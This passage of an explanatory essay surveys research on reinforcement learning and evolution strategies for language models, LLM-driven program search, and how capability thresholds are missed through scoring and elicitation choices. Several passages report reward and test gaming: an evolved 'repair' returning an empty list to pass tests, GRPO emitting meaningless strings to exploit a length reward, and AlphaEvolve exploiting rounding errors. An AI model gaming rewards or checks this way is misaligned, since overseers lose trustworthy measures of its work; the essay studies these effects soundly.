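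If all eight answers are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving the problem would produce a right answer in fewer than one group in a hundred. Training therefore works mainly on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. The cycle is a best-of-N search whose results are used to train the model, so the user no longer needs the checker.

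The finished model's reasoning also looks like a search. It may try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. Models not trained with reinforcement learning sometimes do this too. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) print an answer by one such model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, to a question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number of residents and rejects it as impossible. Its second attempt leads to the equation 900 = 1,924, which it also rejects. Its third gives 73, the right answer.

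Yue and colleagues present this as evidence of sound reasoning in the untrained model, but the third attempt contains two mistakes. The model gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel when it subtracts. The model was searching, using its own judgment of what looked wrong as the scoring rule, and it missed both mistakes.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated how much of the benefit comes from learned judgement. They gave 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to Qwen3-4B-Base and to a version of it they had trained with GRPO. Training raised the score on a single try from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The trained model's answers were twice as long and contained "Wait" about 5.7 times each, up from 0.3.

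They then generated answers with the untrained model, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. This replaced only 4 per cent of tokens and raised the score to 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine-tenths of the full gain. Just starting every one of the untrained model's answers with "Alright", as the trained model does, achieved a third of the gain.

A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after a formula when the model was about to start a new heading cut the score to 4.5 per cent. Reflective words helped only in the right places, and most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The untrained model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but made poor choices at a few important points. Long reasoning of this kind is partly a search, but it depends on good choices about what to write next and when to check it.

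### Does the training add ability?

Those results leave open whether the trained model can solve anything that the untrained one, or base model, could not solve with enough tries. Yue and colleagues had started this dispute in April 2025 by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, and measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one success in k tries, for k up to 1,024 on some tests.

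The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a set of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not.

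Longer training widened the gap on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on problems left out of its training.

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
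| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample but reduces the number of problems the model can solve. They argued that a model can exceed its own limits by learning from a stronger model's solutions. Their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark is slightly too strong. On MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, models trained with each of the six methods they compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at k = 256, though scores so close to 100 per cent left little room for a difference.

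Guessing is a more serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. They saw a similar pattern in the 18 of 30 that remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

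If training only makes likely answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du tested this in October 2025. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of every whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the two-token example, this increases the probability of "ab" from 40 to 61 per cent. Lowering the temperature applies the same power one token at a time, which strengthens the misleading preference for "b" as the first token and cuts "ab" to 16 per cent.

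Nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them with a search:

1. Write the next 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random point in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions' probabilities under the base model, raised to the fourth power, and correct for how readily the sampler proposes each version. Keep the new version if it comes out ahead, and sometimes even if it doesn't.
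4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1.

Karan and Du's search needs no checker and no training, but on MATH500 it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with GRPO on three small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 21.3% |
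| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO in mathematics, which GRPO had trained on, and beat it in programming. Its large lead in programming with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO training had made that model worse at programming. Sampling at a low temperature alone also gave two-thirds of the gain that GRPO gave on MATH500.

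Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in October 2026. On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. The benefit was smaller partly because their ordinary sampling already used a low temperature. But even measured from the low-temperature score, power sampling recovered 61 per cent of the gain from GRPO in Karan and Du's tests, compared with 18 per cent in Zhang's. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement over greedy decoding, and more of the answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. They tested one version of the sampler, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version 7 to 40 times as fast, but its tests did not include AIME.

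Zhang and colleagues also repeated Yue and colleagues' comparison on the 120 AIME problems. "Combined" refers to the base model with the trained model's choice substituted wherever the two disagreed.

| Qwen3-4B | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

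The trained model still led at 128 tries but no longer did at 256. The combination did best at 256, which suggests that the trained model's choices are useful on problems it fails to solve itself, perhaps because its own answers are too similar. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not show that training creates new lines of reasoning.

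Other replies argue that the total at k = 256 hides real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries were solved after training, while others it had solved no longer were, so the total could fall even as the model learned to solve new problems. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance per try would fail all 256 tries 77 per cent of the time, and might then succeed in a second round without any training. More convincingly, the same paper reports that training only on the hardest group of problems raised the total above the base model's on difficult tests.

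*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 120 billion tries. If training raises that rate to 90 per cent, it succeeds about once in 200. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but it would usually solve within 256 tries a problem that no feasible amount of sampling could have solved before.

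I think the dispute is therefore largely about where to draw the line. There is strong evidence that current training makes right answers easier to sample, but weaker evidence that it extends what a model can solve with hundreds of tries. The tests cover only fairly small open models with modest amounts of training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. OpenAI has not released the base model behind o1, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison for o1.

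## Evolutionary search over programs and network weights, 1965 to 2026

An evolution strategy improves a language model by making random changes to all its weights, testing the changed copies, and moving the original towards the copies that did better. It does this without evaluating individual tokens, whereas reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful answers more likely. Engineers have used such strategies since the 1960s, but until 2025 researchers generally thought them unworkable for networks with billions of weights.

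### Perturb, score, combine

In the mid-1960s Ingo Rechenberg, then a student in Berlin, tried to find the shape of a hinged plate that had the least drag in a wind tunnel. The plate had five hinges with 51 settings each, which allowed about 345 million shapes. Rechenberg changed the settings at random, measured the drag, and kept the new shape only if the drag had fallen. After a few hundred trials the plate was almost flat, and a flat plate has the least drag.

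This first version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Later versions create a population of offspring at each step. Natural evolution strategies, from around 2010, move the parent by a weighted sum of all the random changes instead of selecting the best offspring, so even a bad offspring helps show which direction to avoid.

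### Solutions nobody had in mind

Evolutionary methods were better known for odd solutions than for strong ones. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without the clock an engineer would normally use to time the signal. After several thousand generations it distinguished them reliably. Some of the cells it depended on had no wired path to the output, so they must have affected the rest through physical effects other than the wiring. The same design worked less well on another part of the chip.

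Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of other researchers collected stories of evolutionary systems finding unexpected solutions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In a student contest at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won by playing extremely distant moves, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash when they tried to store a large enough board. In another experiment, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program. Its repair always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests only checked that the output was in order.

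These surprising solutions are poor evidence that evolution is a powerful search method. An engineer could easily build a tone detector with a clock, and returning an empty list is trivial. The designers had missed how much their scoring rules allowed. Judging the power of the search requires comparing it with the best alternative on the same problem.

### A few million weights

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They used evolution strategies to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies, and got results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies were easy to spread over many computers because each computer only had to report a score. However, they needed more trials than reinforcement learning,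 and the networks had at most a few million weights.

Large language models have thousands of times as many weights. According to Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, researchers neglected the method because they assumed it could not scale that far. Qiu and colleagues claimed to refute this belief, so they had an interest in describing it as widespread, but others had put it in writing. In a 2019 theoretical analysis, Vemula and colleagues found that the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number. By that rule, going from 3 million weights to 7 billion would make the search about 5 million times as hard.

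Earlier attempts to evolve language models mostly avoided changing all the weights. One team evolved only 325 weights in a model's last layer, and another evolved up to 1,600 in a small add-on. A genetic algorithm that changed about 9.5 million weights did worse than ordinary training. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues changed all the weights of large models, using a related method that tests two altered copies at a time. It saved a lot of memory, but according to Qiu and colleagues it performed no better than the alternatives.

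### Thirty copies of a language model

In September 2025 Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, reported that a plain evolution strategy could train every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step of the method works like this:

1. Make N copies of the model, adding different random noise to every weight of each. The noise has a typical size σ.
2. Have each copy answer the same training questions, always choosing the most probable token, and record its reward.
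3. Standardise the rewards across the copies, as GRPO does across a group of answers.
4. Move the original model's weights according to the rule below, and start again.

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Z_n × ε_n) over the N copies

Here ε_n is the noise in copy n before scaling by σ, Z_n is that copy's standardised reward, and α sets the step size.

Suppose there are three copies, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their standardised rewards are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the noise added to one weight was +1.0, −0.5 and +0.4 respectively, the rule lowers that weight by 0.245α, because the noise raised it more in the worst copy than in the best. The program does this for all of the billions of weights at once.

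The copies don't have to exist at the same time. The program stores only the random seed for each one, uses it to regenerate the same noise, and changes the model layer by layer. Unlike ordinary training, it doesn't trace errors backwards through the network, so it needs little more memory than running the model does.

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, far fewer than earlier work did. They say that earlier work used 10,000 or more, even for much smaller networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest population that Salimans's team used at 1,440.

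The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The reinforcement learning column shows the best of three baselines, which were two versions of GRPO and the older method PPO.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution |
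|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of trials on training questions. They used the same evolution settings for all seven models but tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each. In most cases evolution matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the trials, whereas Salimans's team had found that evolution needed more trials than reinforcement learning.

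In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for short answers, without checking whether they were right. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution did not, even though it had no such penalty, and its results varied much less between runs. The researchers suggest that evolution is less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because it favours a region of weights in which most copies do well, and a trick that works for one exact set of weights often fails for nearby ones.

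### What other groups found

Two groups outside Cognizant trained models on Countdown with the same kind of evolution strategy. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' method with a different implementation of GRPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-4B.

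| Countdown test | Model | Evolution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

Abdi and colleagues reproduced the results for evolution, but their GRPO runs did far better than the original ones. Much of evolution's original lead may therefore have come from a weak GRPO baseline. They also tested both models on three sets of mathematics problems. Including Countdown, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gaps as 3 to 4 percentage points, but the gap for Llama on Countdown was 22 points.

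Hoy and colleagues found that evolution, run for 300 steps, beat reinforcement learning on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. In *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models averaged 72.1 per cent on GSM8K with plain evolution, 73.3 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 73.5 with a modified evolution strategy that concentrates on harder problems. On these figures, evolution, which many people had written off, is roughly as good as reinforcement learning.

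Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 45.9 per cent over six tests with evolution and 47.1 with GRPO when given one try per question. With 32 tries, the averages were 80.4 with evolution and 77.0 with GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 44.1 with one try and 78.6 with 32. GRPO had therefore reduced the share of questions it could solve at least once in 32 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, while evolution had increased it. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where evolution raised the 32-try average by only 0.1 points and slightly lowered the single-try score.

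Evolution has also worked on a task with no obvious link to mathematics. Three of the Cognizant researchers worked on *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which used evolution to train models to judge whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. The model answered the question in one conversation and said whether it knew the answer in another. It earned 2 points if it said it knew and its answer was right, nothing if it said it knew and its answer was wrong, and 1 point whenever it said it didn't know. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate skill, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2.

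### Lost abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions. With evolution, the Countdown score had nearly stopped rising after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. By the end, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, which Abdi and colleagues blamed for the forgetting.

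In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by evolution on four tasks in turn lost much of its skill at the earlier ones when each task got 300 steps. With 100 steps per task it kept that skill, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the score of the model trained with GRPO rose to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

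Ba and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their tests, evolution also moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, but the models mostly kept their other abilities, so moving the weights a long way need not cause forgetting. Most of the improvement remained when they undid the smallest changes, which made up over 90 per cent of the total in some models. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted to its small training set. Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, as did Hoy and colleagues. But Ba and colleagues trained on different problems and used other tests of lost ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size.

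### Why thirty copies are enough

An older explanation of evolution strategies is that they estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. Ordinary training calculates this direction, while an evolution strategy estimates it by trying random changes and seeing which ones help. Xingwen Zhang, Clune and Kenneth Stanley found in 2017 that the estimated and calculated directions agreed consistently, but they used populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Thirty random samples are too few to estimate the direction accurately in a space of 7 billion dimensions.

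Gan and Isola (2026) offer a different explanation in *Neural Thickets*. They argue that good solutions are so common near a pretrained model's weights that almost any search will find some. Gan had also worked on the 2025 paper. They added random noise to copies of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counted how often a copy did better than the original. The share of better copies rose with model size. Most of these copies improved at one task and got worse at others, which may be one reason for the forgetting.

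Gan and Isola then dropped the step-by-step search. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours RandOpt, because the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered only once. When these models voted too, all three rivals reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with one 7-billion-parameter model. A single RandOpt copy did much worse than fifty voting together.

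Some of the gain was also superficial. RandOpt brought Qwen2.5-3B to 86.7 per cent on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture.

RandOpt failed on networks without pretraining and on a very small pretrained model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues likewise found that training a language model from scratch by evolution takes very large populations. They made such populations practical by building each layer's noise from two thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. With up to 1,048,576 copies per step, they trained a small language model that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

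If good solutions are common only around large pretrained models, nobody could have discovered in 2017 what Qiu and colleagues found in 2025. Rechenberg's method was sixty years old by then, but the Qwen2.5 models in the experiment had been available for only a year. Given the networks of 2017, it was reasonable to believe that the method could not scale, though this turned out to be wrong for later networks.

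### Better parents from worse offspring

Dailey and colleagues, in the same laboratory as Qiu, found that training still works when none of the copies is better than the parent, so the abundance of good solutions cannot be the whole explanation. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per step. At first many copies did better than the parent. Partway through training, every copy was worse than the parent at step after step, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown and in a small image-recognition network with 60,000 weights and no pretraining.

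The copies perform worse than the parent because it is already well adjusted, so a large random change does damage in many directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, all such changes have almost the same length and do roughly the same damage. Standardising the rewards subtracts this shared loss and leaves the differences between copies, which depend partly on whether each one happened to move in a useful direction.

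Dailey and colleagues split each copy's noise into two parts. The useful part is a single number, u, which measures how far the noise extends along the gradient. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its square averages 1. The other part is spread over the remaining d − 1 dimensions and has a length of about √(d − 1), where d is the number of weights.

Assume for now that the reward changes in a straight line near the parent. A copy's reward then depends only on u, and its standardised reward is simply u. The update multiplies the noise by this reward, with different effects on the two parts:

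- Along the gradient, the copy contributes α × u × u, or αu². This is never negative, because a copy that moved the wrong way gets a negative weight, which turns its contribution round. The average is α, however many copies there are.
- In the other dimensions, the copy contributes an irrelevant step with a typical length of α√(d − 1). These steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so averaging N of them divides the length by √N.

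useful component = α

noise = α√((d − 1)/N)

For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the useful component. Without averaging, it would be about 84,000 times as large.

A step that is almost entirely noise can still help because the damage grows with the square of the distance moved. Let C stand for how sharply the reward falls away from the parent, added up over all dimensions. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the damage to an average copy and to the updated parent is:

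damage to a copy = σ²C/2

damage to the updated parent = α²C/(2N)

With the experiment's settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30), random changes lower the updated parent's accuracy by 1/120 as much as they lower the average copy's. If the average copy loses 12 percentage points, the parent loses only 0.1. A useful component of the update worth 0.2 points would then leave the parent more accurate than before, even though every copy had done much worse.

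Adding copies helps only until the noise stops doing noticeable damage. In the Sudoku test, the gain per step levelled off at a population of about 30, which fits the model. Dailey and colleagues also tried noise a tenth as large. Some copies then beat the parent, but training made less progress, because any change of weights shifts accuracy slightly and unpredictably, which hid the small differences between copies. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update, worked less well than combining all of them.

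Hoy and colleagues' measurements support the claim that nearly all the movement is noise. If it is, the distance from the original weights after T steps should be about α√(dT/N), as in a random walk. For their 4-billion-parameter model, this gives 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8. They also blended the weights of an evolved model and a GRPO model in various proportions, and the blends worked about as well as the originals.

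Dailey and colleagues' algebra suggests that their method estimates the gradient, though very inaccurately, because the average update still points along it. A large model tolerates the errors. The mechanism therefore seems less radical than their description of it as a new paradigm that differs from gradient descent. Gan and Isola's account fits the start of training, when many copies are better than the parent, but can't explain the later stage, when none are.

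### Programs that language models rewrite

For decades, researchers evolved computer programs by changing their code at random, but most random changes produce code that doesn't run. A language model can generate changes that often make sense and usually produce code that runs.

In December 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch prompts a language model with a few of the best programs so far to write a better one. It runs and scores the new program, then adds it to the collection if it works. The model writes only a short function, and people write the rest of the program and the scoring rule.

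One problem FunSearch worked on is a larger version of the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that, for each feature, are all the same or all different. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest collection known before FunSearch had 496. A program that FunSearch evolved builds one with 512. Anyone can check this collection without trusting the language model that FunSearch uses. Each of the 130,816 pairs of cards in it has exactly one third card that would complete a trio, and the check is that none of those third cards is in the collection. This doesn't show that 512 is the maximum.

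AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs instead of one short function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, and anyone can verify it by expanding the formulas and comparing every term with the definition of matrix multiplication. Methods with 46 multiplications were already known, but they require a × b to equal b × a. That isn't always true when the entries are themselves matrices, so those methods can't be nested to multiply larger matrices as Strassen's can.

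Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which reported a broader test on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. One problem was about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved that the construction works, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

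The mathematicians had the same problem as the people who had evolved a sorting program. AlphaEvolve often found candidates that scored well only because of rounding errors or a careless scoring rule, so the mathematicians had to rewrite the rule and start again.

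## How a capability threshold is noticed after it has been crossed

A careless scoring rule can also make a capable system look incapable, which matters most when safety rules depend on the score. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator says different safeguards apply. Developers have set thresholds for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. A system can cross a threshold unnoticed if the test gives no credit for partial progress, if the testers don't bring out the system's best performance, or if nobody tests it until later.

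### Steady progress that looks sudden

Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a system must get all of them right. Improving its accuracy per step from 50 to 70 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task by less than 3 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 80 to 95 per cent raises it by 49. On a test of 100 such tasks, a system that gets 60 per cent of steps right would score zero more often than not. Anyone who saw only the scores would think that it couldn't do the task at all, and that a slightly better successor had suddenly learned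 how.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

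In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92 per cent of the jumps in performance reported for one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the right option highest. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that small models did better than chance, but by too little for a small test to detect.

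Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to write out a long answer correctly. Later results support parts of both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) identifies tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) reports that the jump came earlier when weaker models were trained directly on a task, which in some cases made it possible to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed.

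For someone deciding on safeguards, the jump is real even if the underlying progress is smooth. A ten-step cyberattack may do a lot of harm if it succeeds but does little if it fails at the ninth step. Testers could get early warning by measuring each step separately, but they have to know in advance which steps matter. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo chose their smoother scoring rules after others had reported the jumps.

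METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a measure that is less prone to sudden jumps. This measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a system completes half the time. In the simple model above, a system that gets 90 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of about seven steps. At 95 per cent the chain grows to about 14 steps, and at 99 per cent to about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so progress is visible at every level of accuracy. Real tasks differ from this simple model because an AI system can correct its mistakes.

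The measure still depends on the tasks in the test. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the results covered tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This is evidence of a weakness, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish hopeless designs from ones that were nearly good enough.

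### Two scores on the same day

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a system is capable of. Step-by-step prompting was an early sign of how much elicitation can matter, and it still matters for newer models.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games whose rules the player must work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation, which is behind the games, published two results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each result used a different harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

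| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The best score with the Provider Adapter cost less than the best score with the Standard harness, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the difference. Even at the lowest effort setting, the model did better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to what a customer could get out of Astra.

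OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reports that two similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

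Comparing scores across the two harnesses leads to the opposite mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was still a large improvement, but part of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

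### What three hundred dollars leaves out

The budget matters more for some problems. The research group Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose difficult and important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the resulting test of 68 problems. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that a program can check.

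GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved five in all.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so each would have counted as a failure under the official limit. Luck also played a part, since Astra failed on each of these problems at least once. More money didn't always help, as most of the other problems got two to five attempts each, 172 in total, without success. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run.

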